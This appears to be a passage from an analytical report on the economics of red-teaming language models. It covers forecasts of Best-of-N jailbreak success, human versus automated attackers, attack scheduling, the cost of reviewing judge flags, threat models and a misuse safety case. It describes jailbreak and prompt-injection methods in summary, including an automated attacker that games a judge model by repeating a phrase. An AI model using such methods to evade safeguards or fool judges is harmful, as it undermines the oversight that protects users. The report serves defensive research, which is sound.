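The largest uncertainty is how far the line continues. Jones and colleagues checked it over at most three orders of magnitude, but extrapolating from 1,000 test queries to a billion in use would span six. They also assumed that test queries and real ones come from the same source and that attackers don't adapt. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) suggests that the source matters a great deal. It estimates how often 12 models consume extreme amounts of resources, a much milder failure, and the estimates varied substantially with both the model and the mix of prompts.

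### Forecasting repeated attempts

Other forecasts concern an attacker who tries the same request repeatedly. The standard case is Best-of-N, an attack that sends random variations of a request. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) reports that the attack succeeded on 41% of 159 requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 100 variations of each, and on 78% with 10,000. Asking once, without variations, succeeded on 0.6%.

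They found that the attack success rate after N variations, ASR(N), roughly follows

−ln ASR(N) = a × N^(−b).

The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet give b ≈ 0.28 and a ≈ 3.2, for a predicted success rate of about 62% at 1,000 variations and 88% at 100,000. Hughes and colleagues fitted curves to the first 1,000 attempts and used them to predict the results of up to 10,000. Their forecasts were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points and were consistently too low for the models that were easiest to break.

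*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor called SABER, which needs only about 100 tries per request. It allows for some requests being much easier to break than others. A naive forecast uses each request's observed success rate, p, to calculate the chance of at least one success in N tries as 1 − (1 − p)^N. If a request failed 100 times out of 100, p is zero, so the naive forecast is that it will never break.

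SABER instead assumes that the success rates of different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The counts of successes determine its shape, including a number α that describes how many requests have rates close to zero. The forecast from n tries to a larger number N is then

ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^α.

Suppose 60% of requests break within 100 tries and α is 0.4. The unbroken share then falls from 40% to 16% after 1,000 tries and 6% after 10,000. Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 12 combinations of attack, target and judge, using GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B as targets. From 100 tries per request, it predicted the success rate at 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the naive method. SABER can also estimate how many tries an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. In one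 case it predicted that breaking 95% of requests would take 466 tries, and the true figure was 484.

SABER's forecast was below the true rate in 9 of the 12 combinations, which is the dangerous kind of error for a defender. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) gives a likely reason. Both Best-of-N forecasts treat the exponent as fixed, but in Biroli's tests on small open models, the exponent for the unbroken share rose from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 at several hundred. The unbroken share therefore shrinks faster than a fixed exponent implies.

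Biroli fitted several methods to the results of 100 tries and compared their forecasts with actual results for up to 10,000. SABER's estimates of the unbroken share were off by a factor of about 1.7 for one Qwen model and 1.9 for another. Biroli's own model, which has five parameters and lets the exponent change, was off by a factor of about 1.2. An ordinary power law was off by a factor of 20 in the worst case.

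All of these methods are limited by the list of test requests and by the judge that scores the outputs. The list is finite, so after enough tries the curve depends on the single hardest request and no longer describes requests in general. Automated judges can also disagree. On the same outputs, one flagged 4.4% as unsafe and another 0.3%, and a human check agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. Biroli's model forecast well under either judge, but each forecast predicts only what that judge will count as harmful.

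SABER also can't represent a request that a model will never answer, because its formula implies that any request will eventually succeed with enough tries. The forecasts assume that an attacker's tries are independent, so they are most useful for estimating the cost of brute-force attacks and least useful for attackers who read the refusals and change tactics.

### Why one flaw can be enough

The forecasts so far concern how often attacks succeed, but a defender also wants to know whether testers have already found the flaw that an attacker will use. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, a 2001 paper on the economics of computer security, Anderson argues that they probably have not.

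Anderson imagines a large program with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker with a day job tests for 1,000 hours a year and finds about one bug. The defender has the source code, a large staff and help from allies, which add up to 10 million hours a year. On those numbers the defender finds about 10,000 bugs, or 1% of the total. The chance that the attacker's bug is among them is therefore only 1%, although the defender did 10,000 times as much work. (Anderson's paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which would take 100 million hours. The conclusion is the same.)

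This is worse for the defender than the earlier example of a system with 20 flaws, where testing could at least make the attacker's search much longer. With a million flaws, removing 10,000 lengthens the search by only 1%. Anderson's argument depends on the system having so many flaws that different testers find different ones.

He also considers what might help the defender. If only 1% of the bugs matter for security, the attacker needs 100 times as much effort, but can get it by recruiting 100 helpers. Developers could make the critical part of the system small enough to check completely. For an AI system, the nearest equivalent may be a filter that has to recognise only a few dangerous subjects. One fix might also remove many bugs at once. For example, a new compiler could do this if half the bugs were of the same type.

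### When one fix removes many flaws

For language models, the most important possibility seems to be that one fix removes many flaws, because jailbreaks are often variations on one idea. Suppose Anderson's million bugs come in families of equal size, and fixing any bug fixes its whole family. The table shows the chance that the defender, still with 10 million hours, has already fixed the bug the attacker finds.

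| Bugs removed by each fix | Chance that the attacker's bug is already closed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% |

The defender has the same advantage in hours in every row, but its value depends on how many flaws each repair removes. The advantage is nearly useless if each repair removes one flaw and almost decisive if each removes a thousand. Red-teamers should therefore report the kind of weakness they found as well as the number of successful prompts, because a developer who blocks only the reported prompts is still fixing flaws one at a time, as in the first row.

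Real families of attacks differ in size, so testers will tend to find the big ones first, and an attacker can still succeed with a small, unusual one. Fixes also rarely stop every attack in a family, though a broad fix can weaken many attacks at once. Talokar and colleagues added a general safety instruction to Qwen3-Next, which costs almost nothing and applies to every attack. It cut the harmful work completed by an average of 37% across seven languages, and harmless work by about 6%. A filter designed to catch jailbreaks cut harmful work by less than 4% in every language.

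Anderson's bugs are also either present or absent, but a weakness in a language model may appear only some of the time. Hughes and colleagues found that repeating a successful Best-of-N prompt produced a harmful answer about 20% of the time. A tester who tries such a prompt once therefore has about an 80% chance of missing the weakness, and a developer who checks a repair with a single try could easily believe the repair worked when it hadn't.

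Anderson's attacker can search for flaws in private, but someone who searches a closed model risks a ban. Practising on a downloaded model reduces that risk. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues took the 40 most harmful attacks they had developed on gpt-oss 120B and used them unchanged on closed models. The attacks worked 70% of the time on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but 17.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.7 and 15% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The developer of GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Flash would have missed most of the search if it had watched only its own traffic.

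## Dividing the work between people and machines

With $5,000 left to spend on testing, a developer could buy 25 more hours from an expert at $200 an hour, or about 10,000 more automated ten-turn conversations at 49 cents each. The economic rule is to spend each dollar on whichever option would uncover more flaws. As one option runs out of easily found flaws, the developer shifts money to the other, until both yield the same per dollar.

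Suppose the money comes in blocks of $5,000, and each block finds this many new flaws:

| Block | Automated attacks | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 4 |
| Second | 4 | 3 |
| Third | 1 | 2 |
| Fourth | 0 | 1 |

With $20,000, the best split is two blocks of automated attacks and two of expert testing, which together find 23 flaws. Automated attacks alone would find 17, and experts alone 10. The next block should go to the experts because they would find 2 more flaws, while automated attacks would find only 1, even though automated attacks have averaged 8 flaws per block so far and the experts 3.5.

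In practice, nobody has such a table. Flaws also differ in severity. If an expert's finding matters, on average, five times as much as an automated one, the best split of the $20,000 is three blocks for experts and one for automation. The two methods also affect each other's results. A flaw that both find counts only once, and an expert can make automated attacks more productive, as in FAR.AI's tests.

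The average cost per finding can be much lower than the cost of each additional one. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) tested AI agents on breaking into a practice computer network, which is ordinary security testing and not an attack on an AI system. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 confirmed 27 flaws for $72.30, or $2.68 each. With Opus 4.8 it confirmed 31 for $112.40, or $3.63 each, so the four extra flaws cost about $10 apiece. The paper estimates that a junior human tester would charge $1,200 to $2,400 for similar coverage, or $39 to $77 per flaw. The agent is still much cheaper, but the designers deliberately filled the network with weaknesses, and the human fee also buys judgement and advice on repairs.

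### People and machines on the same targets

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, often after testing with fixed lists of known attacks. Attacks that adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

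Some of these attacks were automated. In one, a search program had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite earlier attempts, using feedback from the target and from a critic model. Others came from a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The search and the contest shared 29 scenarios, all of them prompt injections against AI agents:

| Attacker | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
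| Best participant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated search, up to 800 queries each | 69% |

Two other people tried all 29 scenarios and both did worse than the search, so whether a person beats it depends on the person. The 100% figure also compares a crowd with a single run of the search in each scenario. Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would do much better, because results varied widely between runs. A single run usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so a tester following the rule would switch to new runs, or to people, long before the 800th query.

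The order of work also affects the cost. The search broke about 20 of the 29 scenarios and left 9. The contest's prize money averages $500 for each of its 40 challenges. At that rate, sending people to all 29 scenarios would cost $14,500, or about $1,600 for each one the search missed. Sending them only to the remaining nine would cost $4,500. The real saving is probably smaller, since the remaining scenarios are harder than average and prize money understates the labour, but it still makes sense to run the cheap search first.

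Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, found a clearer advantage for automation. They analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people at 30 security puzzles, such as getting a chatbot to reveal a secret. Dreadnode, a company that sells red-teaming software, ran the puzzles. People who used any automation on a puzzle solved it 69.5% of the time, while those who worked only by hand solved it 47.6% of the time.

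When manual work succeeded, it was faster, taking a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automated work. (The paper calls this 5.2 times as fast, but the ratio of its medians is 7.7.) Manual sessions also averaged only 8 attempts, compared with about 473 for automated ones, which matters to an attacker who risks a ban with each message.

Neither gap measures the effect of automation alone. As Mulla and colleagues point out, few people write a program for a puzzle they can solve by hand in five minutes, so the quick solutions are mostly manual. People who can write such programs may also be better attackers. The paper's recommendation to combine human ideas with automated execution is plausible, but these data don't establish it. People who mixed the two methods solved 63.1% of their puzzles, against 76.9% for those who only automated. Perhaps many in the mixed group turned to automation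 only after failing by hand, which would mean that they faced harder puzzles.

Both studies used models that are now old. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-Red, its specially trained attacker, succeeded in 84% of scenarios from an earlier prompt injection contest, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The target was GPT-5.1. An ordinary GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack, and did better when it could test drafts on the target.

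The 13% is consistent with the 100% from the earlier contest because OpenAI's paper compares average success rates, while Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as broken if anyone broke it. If twenty people each had an independent 13% chance, at least one would succeed 94% of the time. The average is more relevant to a developer hiring one typical tester, and the combined result to one running a large contest.

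Training a model specifically to attack mattered most on difficult targets. Wallace and colleagues had GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 try to steal data from a coding agent in ten test scenarios. The two models progressed at a similar rate on the easy scenarios, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. A developer without its own trained attacker may therefore find that human testers become the better buy much sooner than they do for OpenAI.

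OpenAI supplements its automated tests with outside attackers. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts in automated tests of prompt injections hidden in outside material. Gray Swan also tried 1,810 attacks from its contests. With 15 attempts per scenario, at least one succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time. At the 0.21% failure rate in OpenAI's own tests, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. The comparison is loose because the scenarios differed, but it suggests that attacks from another source can reveal weaknesses that a developer's own tests miss.

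### Choosing which attacks to try first

A tester with a library of known attacks may not have the budget to try every attack on every request. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) compares ways of ordering 30 published attacks when each harmful request gets at most five attempts, stopping at the first success.

The scheduler, the program that sets the order of the attacks, can use past success rates, which the researchers measured on 50 other requests. It can also use guidance from GPT-4o, which ranks the attacks after reading descriptions of the request, the attacks and the target. A third input is live feedback, the results on earlier requests to the same target. The table gives the share of requests broken within five attempts, for GPT-5.2 alone and behind LlamaGuard, a filter model from Meta.

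| Information used | GPT-5.2 alone | Behind LlamaGuard |
|---|---|---|
| None (random order) | 19% | Not reported |
| Model guidance | 55% | Not reported |
| Live feedback | 64% | Not reported |
| Past rates | 77% | 19% |
| Past rates and guidance | 79% | 28% |
| Past rates and feedback | 77.6% | 25.4% |
| All three | 79.8% | 34.6% |

On GPT-5.2 alone, past success rates worked nearly as well by themselves as with the other information, which added less than three percentage points. But those rates came from tests without the LlamaGuard filter. With the filter, the attack with the best record dropped out of the top ten, and the seventh-ranked attack became the best. Old results are least reliable just after a developer changes its safeguards, when those safeguards most need testing.

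Feedback corrects the ranking gradually. One method, Thompson sampling, tracks each attack's estimated success rate and how uncertain that estimate is. In this study, an attack with a past success rate of 80% starts as if it had 5 successes and 2 failures, which gives an estimate of 71%. Three failures in a row lower the estimate to 50%. Before each request, the scheduler draws a random value from each attack's range of plausible rates and tries the attacks in order of those values. As a result, attacks with little evidence behind them are still tried occasionally.

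Thompson sampling costs almost nothing to run, but using a model for guidance can cost more than the attacks. On GPT-5.2 alone, ranking took about 11,900 tokens per request, while the attacks took about 2,400. Roughly 90% of the ranking input was the same text each time. If repeated tokens cost a tenth as much as new ones, and all the models charge the same price, the ranking costs as much as about 2,300 new tokens.

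Applying the rule about the next dollar leads to different results for the two targets. On GPT-5.2 alone, adding guidance to past rates and feedback broke 2.2% more of the requests and used about 105,000 tokens for each extra request broken. Behind LlamaGuard, it broke 9.2% more and saved some attack tokens, so each extra request took about 16,000 tokens. At $10 per million tokens, each extra request broken costs $1.05 on GPT-5.2 alone and 16 cents behind LlamaGuard. Both costs are low, but guidance is better value when old results no longer apply.

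A scheduler that always starts with the attack most likely to succeed and stops once one works will keep finding the same weakness across requests. A tester who wants to find different flaws should reserve some attempts for attacks ranked among the least likely to succeed.

### When checking costs more than attacking

Somebody has to check the apparent successes of automated attacks. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 automated attempts, and the judge model wrongly flags 2% of them as successes. Reviewing those 200 false alarms at ten minutes each takes about 33 hours. At $200 an hour, the review costs roughly $6,700, compared with $220 for the attempts themselves at 2.2 cents each.

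If ten attempts did succeed, the reviewer has to read those too, and each confirmed success costs about $720 in total. Halving the false alarm rate would cut the bill by nearly half, while making the attempts free would cut it by 3%. Running ten times as many attempts would require over eight working weeks of review.

In a case study from Dreadnode, *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), an AI agent ran 7,727 trials against Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours. The software classed 232 findings as critical. If each took ten minutes to check, a person would need about 39 hours, or about 13 times as long as the attack.

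Additional judge models can do some of this checking, but they add to the bill, and judging already took more than half of the spending in both AutoRISE runs. For *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco had a panel of five judge models recheck 6,840 apparent successes. The panel's verdicts would cost about $2,050 at 6 cents each, the price given earlier for judging a ten-turn conversation. People spending ten minutes on each apparent success would need 1,140 hours, which would cost $228,000.

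The panel confirmed 15.5% of the apparent successes in one set of attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 and 93.8% in a set on Fable 5.1, so a budget that assumes a fixed rate of false alarms can be badly wrong. People also still need to check a sample of replies and decide which judge is more accurate, because Gemini 3.8 Flash classified 20% of the replies as harmful and GPT-6 Astra Pro classified 66.5% as harmful.

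False alarms can also increase as the attacker improves, because an attacker that learns from a judge's scores can learn to fool the judge. Nasr and colleagues saw an attacker raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed nothing useful about the defence. They checked all their successful attacks by hand.

Confirmed flaws then need triage (sorting by severity and removing duplicates) and repair. Ordinary software projects have already run short of capacity for both. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes how cURL, a networking tool that billions of devices use, stopped paying bounties in early 2026 after AI-generated reports overwhelmed its staff. Submission forms, detectors of AI-written text and reputation checks had not solved the problem. Mozilla, which used Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws, made 423 security fixes to Firefox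 in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025.

Finding a flaw protects people only if someone acts on it. If testers confirm 60 flaws a month and engineers can repair 20, the backlog grows by 40 a month, and the next dollar should probably go to repair. Grouping the flaws by cause also helps. Dreadnode's 232 critical findings came from three types of attack and five ways of altering the text, so a few broad fixes might address most of them.

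Developers can avoid some human review by using attacks directly as training data. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red and used programs and models to reject invalid ones. A false alarm then wastes a little computing instead of ten minutes of someone's time, although too many false alarms could teach the model to refuse harmless requests. OpenAI reports that intensive automated red-teaming also found universal jailbreaks, which the company used to improve GPT-5.6's safeguards.

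### Whether people remain necessary

The best argument for human testers is that somebody has to decide what to look for. When OpenAI used GPT-Red to test an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office, people gave GPT-Red three aims: cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red achieved all three. But a test built around those aims wouldn't reveal whether the agent also gave customers dangerous advice.

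Some failures are hard to test for because nobody anticipated them. Red-teamers working on GPT-4o's speech mode found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice. An automated search for harmful answers could have produced the same recordings and marked them all as safe, because the words were harmless. OpenAI's researchers also note that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses.

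*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should support human judgement, partly because the field has no standard measure of success in red teaming. The paper also raises concerns about how testers develop their skills. If machines take over the easy attacks that beginners learn from, fewer people may become experts who can handle the hard cases. That loss wouldn't appear in the budget of the developer that automated the work.

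The case against relying on people is that their lead in inventing attacks is shrinking. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among the attacks their search produced. By July 2026, an early version of GPT-Red had found a type of prompt injection that was new to its developers, though another team discovered it at about the same time. The attack worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol after further training. Automated attackers also repeat themselves less than they used to. Training GPT-Red against many different defenders made it look for each one's weaknesses instead of reusing one attack.

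How much of red-teaming machines can take over probably depends on whether success can be scored automatically. GPT-Red learned from whether each attack had worked, and for many prompt injections a program can determine that by checking whether a secret leaked.

People can train an automated attacker only after they have decided what counts as harm. For jailbreaks, OpenAI used scoring guides that describe a maximally harmful answer.

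People will therefore probably keep their advantage longest in choosing aims, noticing unfamiliar harms and checking the judges, and lose it soonest in writing attacks towards a fixed goal. A developer can test this on its own systems by giving human testers a set share of the budget, running the automated attackers first, and counting only the serious flaws that people find afterwards. If that count stays near zero over several releases, additional money would be better spent elsewhere.

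## Choosing the attackers to test against

Testers can't imitate every possible attacker, so a developer has to decide which ones its safeguards must stop. The threat model records that decision. It should state each attacker's aim, skill, money, time and access, and how much the attacker minds being caught.

NIST's draft guidance on misuse, from January 2025, also recommends that developers list the chain of tasks that leads to harm and identify which tasks the model makes easier. It treats a criminal group and a state as separate cases even if both want the same capability, because they would use it differently. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends stating the attacker in the safeguard's requirements. Testers can check whether an unskilled person with $500 and a month gets useful help with a cyberattack, but not whether a model "prevents cyberattacks".

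### Four attackers

The table describes four attackers who need different tests. The amounts are illustrative, except the $30,000, which comes from a safety case discussed below.

| Attacker | Aim | Skill at jailbreaking | Money | Time | Access | If caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious user | To see what the model will say | Little | Under $50 | An evening | One account | Stops |
| Fraudster | Profit | Some | Whatever pays | Open-ended | Many accounts, some stolen | Opens another account |
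| Lone actor | Mass harm | Little | Under $30,000 | Weeks to a year | A few accounts | The plan probably ends |
| Well-funded group | Weapons, spying or sabotage | Experts on staff | Millions | Years | Many accounts and its own computers | Absorbs the loss |

Automated persuasion, at about 23 cents a conversation by the earlier estimate, changes some of these rows much more than others.

If someone shares a program that automates jailbreak attempts, a curious user who would have given up after three refusals can leave it running all evening. This could greatly increase the number of jailbreaks, but probably not the amount of harm, because few of these users would act on the answers.

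For a fraudster, automation mostly saves labour, so tricking a shop's chatbot pays at much smaller sums. It matters less for getting advice. UK AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* describes more than 20,000 tests of 14 models on romance scams, identity theft and impersonating a chief executive. Of the responses, 88.5% scored low on whether a criminal could use them directly. Only 5% to 7% looked ready to use or showed specialist insight, and nearly all of those came from downloadable models with weakened or missing safeguards. A fraudster who wants advice can use one of those models and has little reason to jailbreak anything. (The tests covered only text, so they say nothing about faked voices or video.)

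The lone actor gains the most from automation because it replaces an expert they could hardly have hired, and who might well have reported them to the police. The money saved is only about 6% of a $30,000 budget. Ten hours of an expert's time costs $2,000 at the $200 an hour assumed earlier, while 500 automated conversations cost $115. The program still doesn't supply materials, equipment or laboratory experience.

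A well-funded group already employs experts and won't notice a saving of $2,000. It can search for jailbreaks on more models at once, but it could have paid for that anyway.

Cheap persuasion therefore reduces an attacker's need for skill more than the need for money, and it matters most for people who have a motive but lack the skill. This applies only where persuasion works, and it seldom works on the best-defended models.

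No developer can defend equally well against all four types of attacker. In the essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee who worked on the company's safety policy asks whether strong resistance to jailbreaks on a few topics is better than moderate resistance on many. Stopping the lone actor requires strong resistance on a few topics, while moderate resistance has to cover many topics to put off fraudsters and curious users.

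### From red-team hours to risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could turn red-team results into an estimate of harm. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This one concerns lone actors, defined as novices with less than $30,000. An attempt counts if the novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

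The developer first measures how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. Specialists write a set of requests that covers the harmful project, and red-teamers try to get them answered in any order. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as a model without safeguards would give). Each red-teamer's results form a curve showing how many requests they got answered in a given number of hours. To keep the estimate cautious, the red-teamers should be better at jailbreaking than the novices they stand in for, and they should own no shares in the developer.

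Real bans would interrupt the red-teamers' work, so the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their totals. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. If that takes six hours and a red-teamer would have lost three accounts, the developer adds 18 hours.

The developer then enters these times into an "uplift model", which estimates

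added risk = attempts per year × damage per success × (P₁ − P₀),

where P₁ is the average chance of success with the protected AI and P₀ is the average chance without any AI. Both are averages over attackers who give up at different times. To find P₁, Clymer and colleagues assume that attackers make the same requests as they would to an unprotected model, in the same order, but get the answers later:

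p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q).

r is the number of requests answered so far, Q is the number per day that the attacker would make to an unprotected model, and E(r) is the total time spent evading safeguards. The safeguards delay the attacker without changing what they would eventually learn, and some attackers give up before learning it.

### A worked example

The inputs in this example are invented. Suppose ten people a year make an attempt, and each success does $1 billion of damage. Of these people, 60% give up after one month, 25% after three, 10% after six and 5% after twelve. After t months, the chance of success is 0.01% × t² without AI and 0.1% × t² with an unprotected model. A year's work would have a 1.4% chance of success without AI and a 14.4% chance with the unprotected model.

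The average of t² across these attackers is 13.65, so with an unprotected model the expected damage per year is

10 × $1 billion × 0.1% × 13.65 = $137 million.

Without AI it is $14 million, so the unprotected model adds $123 million.

Suppose the attacker needs one answer per eight-hour working day, and evading the safeguards takes ten hours for each answer. A day's progress then takes 18 hours, or 2.25 working days, and someone who persists for a year gets only as far as they would have in 5.3 months without the safeguards. The chance of success falls by a factor of about five, and the expected damage falls to $27 million. The protected model adds $13 million, 89% less than the unprotected model adds.

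The next table shows how the added risk of $13 million changes when one input is halved or doubled.

| Input | Halved | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year, or damage per success | $7 million | $27 million |
| Time each attacker will spend | $3 million | $53 million |
| Chance of success with unprotected AI | $0 | $40 million |
| Hours of evasion per answer | $38 million | $0 |

(The zeros are cases where the attacker would do at least as well without the AI.)

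The attackers' persistence matters most here, because doubling it quadruples the added risk. Red-teaming can't measure persistence, so threat specialists have to estimate it, probably from a small number of past cases. This ranking assumes that success rises with the square of the time spent. If success rose in direct proportion to time, doubling persistence would only double the added risk, and the AI's own capability would matter slightly more than persistence. The safeguards would also cut the added risk by 62% instead of 89%.

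Clymer and colleagues call their calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", and they consider some of its assumptions false but cautious. They also say this kind of safety case is hard to make for harms that take only a few requests or a few days. Even so, a developer has to write down its guesses to do the calculation, so a critic can dispute one of them instead of the whole conclusion.

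### The objection that ten hours is trivial

Some critics argue that jailbreak defences hardly matter for serious attacks, because a capable person can break any model in about ten hours. A three-month project takes about 500 working hours, so ten more would add only 2%. Ten hours is realistic for experts, since UK AISI's team needed 5 to 10 hours for some of the better-defended models.

Many attackers give up early. This limits the risk from curious users, who won't spend ten hours on an attack, but it does less to limit the risk from the lone actor. In the worked example, the 60% who quit after a month account for only 4% of the expected damage from the unprotected model, while the 5% who persist for a year account for 53%. A novice would probably need much longer than an expert, but even 100 hours, if the attacker had to spend them only once, would reduce the added risk by just 22%.

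A better reply is that searching for a jailbreak exposes the attacker. Suppose ten hours of attempts produce 200 flagged messages. If each message has a 1% chance of leading to a police report, the attacker has an 87% chance of being reported before the project has properly started. If each has a 0.1% chance, the attacker's overall chance of being reported is 18%. A fraudster can accept bans as part of doing business, but a report could end a lone actor's plan. This reply holds only if the developer reads the messages its systems flag and the attacker hasn't practised on a downloaded model first.

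The best reply is that a long project needs help many times. If the attacker finds one universal jailbreak that keeps working, the ten hours are a fixed cost and the critics are right. If the developer keeps closing jailbreaks, the attacker has to pay again. With the other inputs from the worked example unchanged, the result depends on how many answers each ten-hour jailbreak yields before it stops working:

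| Answers per jailbreak | Added risk | Reduction from safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | $120 million | 2% |
| 20 | $107 million | 13% |
| 5 | $74 million | 40% |
| 1 | $13 million | 89% |

Needing ten hours to find a jailbreak can therefore be a trivial obstacle for an attacker or a nearly decisive one. A red team that reports only the time to the first jailbreak leaves out how long the jailbreak lasts, which is what a developer most needs to know.

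The developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case updates its models every 24 hours to block known jailbreaks. It pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets if a novice could afford them. It also promises to bring risk back down within a month if a new attack appears. In one simulation with example inputs, a universal jailbreak took three months to push the risk over the developer's limit, because attackers needed time to use it. A real developer that took three months to notice the jailbreak would have no time left to respond before the risk passed the limit.

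### When attackers can choose another model

So far, the comparison has been between one AI model and no AI, but an attacker can also choose a different model. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes broad agreement that people should judge the risk of releasing a model's parameters by its "marginal" effect, meaning how much the release raises or lowers a risk compared with existing alternatives. The same reasoning applies to safeguards. For chemical weapons requests, FAR.AI found cheap universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 but none of Claude Fable 5. If both models are good enough for the attacker's purpose, making Fable 5 twice as hard to break won't prevent the attack, because the attacker can use Grok 4.5.

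More often, the alternative is available but not as good. Suppose a strong model's help is worth $20,000 to an attacker, and a weaker model's help is worth $8,000 and costs $100 to obtain. If jailbreaking the strong model costs $1,000, the attacker uses it and gains $19,000. If jailbreaking costs more than $12,100, the attacker switches to the weaker model and gains $7,900, so the strong model's safeguards have cut the attacker's gain by more than half. Raising the cost beyond $12,100 has no further effect on this attacker, although it may matter later if the weaker model's developer improves that model's safeguards.

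Safeguards move misuse elsewhere only if another model can do the job, the attacker knows about it, and the attacker can get access to it. They prevent more harm if the model has a rare ability or the attacker wants something that only one system can give. For example, someone trying to get vouchers from a shop's chatbot can't get them from a rival model, though they might try another shop.

Anthropic's cybersecurity rules for Fable 5 take into account what other widely available models can do. The company aims to block searches for software flaws that those models couldn't find. It is less worried about flaws they can already find, because defenders benefit from finding and fixing them. Its classifiers still block many searches for these flaws as part of the safety margin.

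Because attackers can switch models, developers also face a coordination problem. If three equally capable models each cost $200 to jailbreak, raising the cost of one or two of them to $5,000 leaves the attacker paying $200. The attacker's cost rises only when the third developer also acts. Each of the first two can truthfully say that its own spending didn't raise that cost, and if all three reason that way, none will act.

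A similar argument influenced Anthropic's policy on releasing models. The company had committed to pausing development if it couldn't put the required protections in place (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*), but it dropped that commitment in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* defends the change partly by arguing that some rivals close behind would see one company's pause as an opportunity. This argument is stronger against pausing than against safeguards, because a developer can improve its safeguards without leaving the market.

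### What open-weight models change

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, limit what the safeguards on closed models can achieve. Their developers can't recall copies or ensure that every copy gets safety updates. Many users will lack the skill or motive to remove a copy's safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but determined attackers may have both.

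A November 2025 update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones and noted that the gap had shrunk. If the gap is nine months, strong safeguards on a closed model delay the misuse of a new ability by about nine months. That delay is useful if defenders use the time well, for example by finding and fixing software flaws with the same ability.

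The developer of an open-weight model has to assume that attackers will alter it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore recommends testing modified versions, such as ones retrained for harmful tasks, and giving auditors full access to the model's parameters. Current safeguards typically fail against the full range of modifications. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models don't include such tests. It also says it is unclear whether developers can make models resist tampering well enough to form a meaningful barrier. For these models, measuring how often the released version refuses mostly tests it against the curious user. To learn about the other three attackers, testers should measure what the model can do with its refusals removed.

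### Whether the attacker can act on the answer

A harmful answer causes damage only if someone uses it. Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, define

expected harm = severity × chance that the user carries it out, given the answer.

They assume that chance falls as "execution cost" rises, which covers the expertise, equipment, time and legal obstacles involved. A language model rated severity and execution cost on five-point scales, and people checked the execution cost ratings.

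Harmful requests in two large collections of real conversations had average scores of 1.35 and 1.13 for how hard they are to carry out, close to the minimum. Those in four common benchmarks scored about 1.5 times as high on average. Chen and colleagues also found that models refuse difficult schemes more reliably than easy ones. Among requests of middling severity, attacks on one of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models succeeded for 34.4% of the easiest to carry out and none of the hardest. It would be better for models to refuse easy schemes more reliably than difficult ones of equal severity, because more people can act on them.

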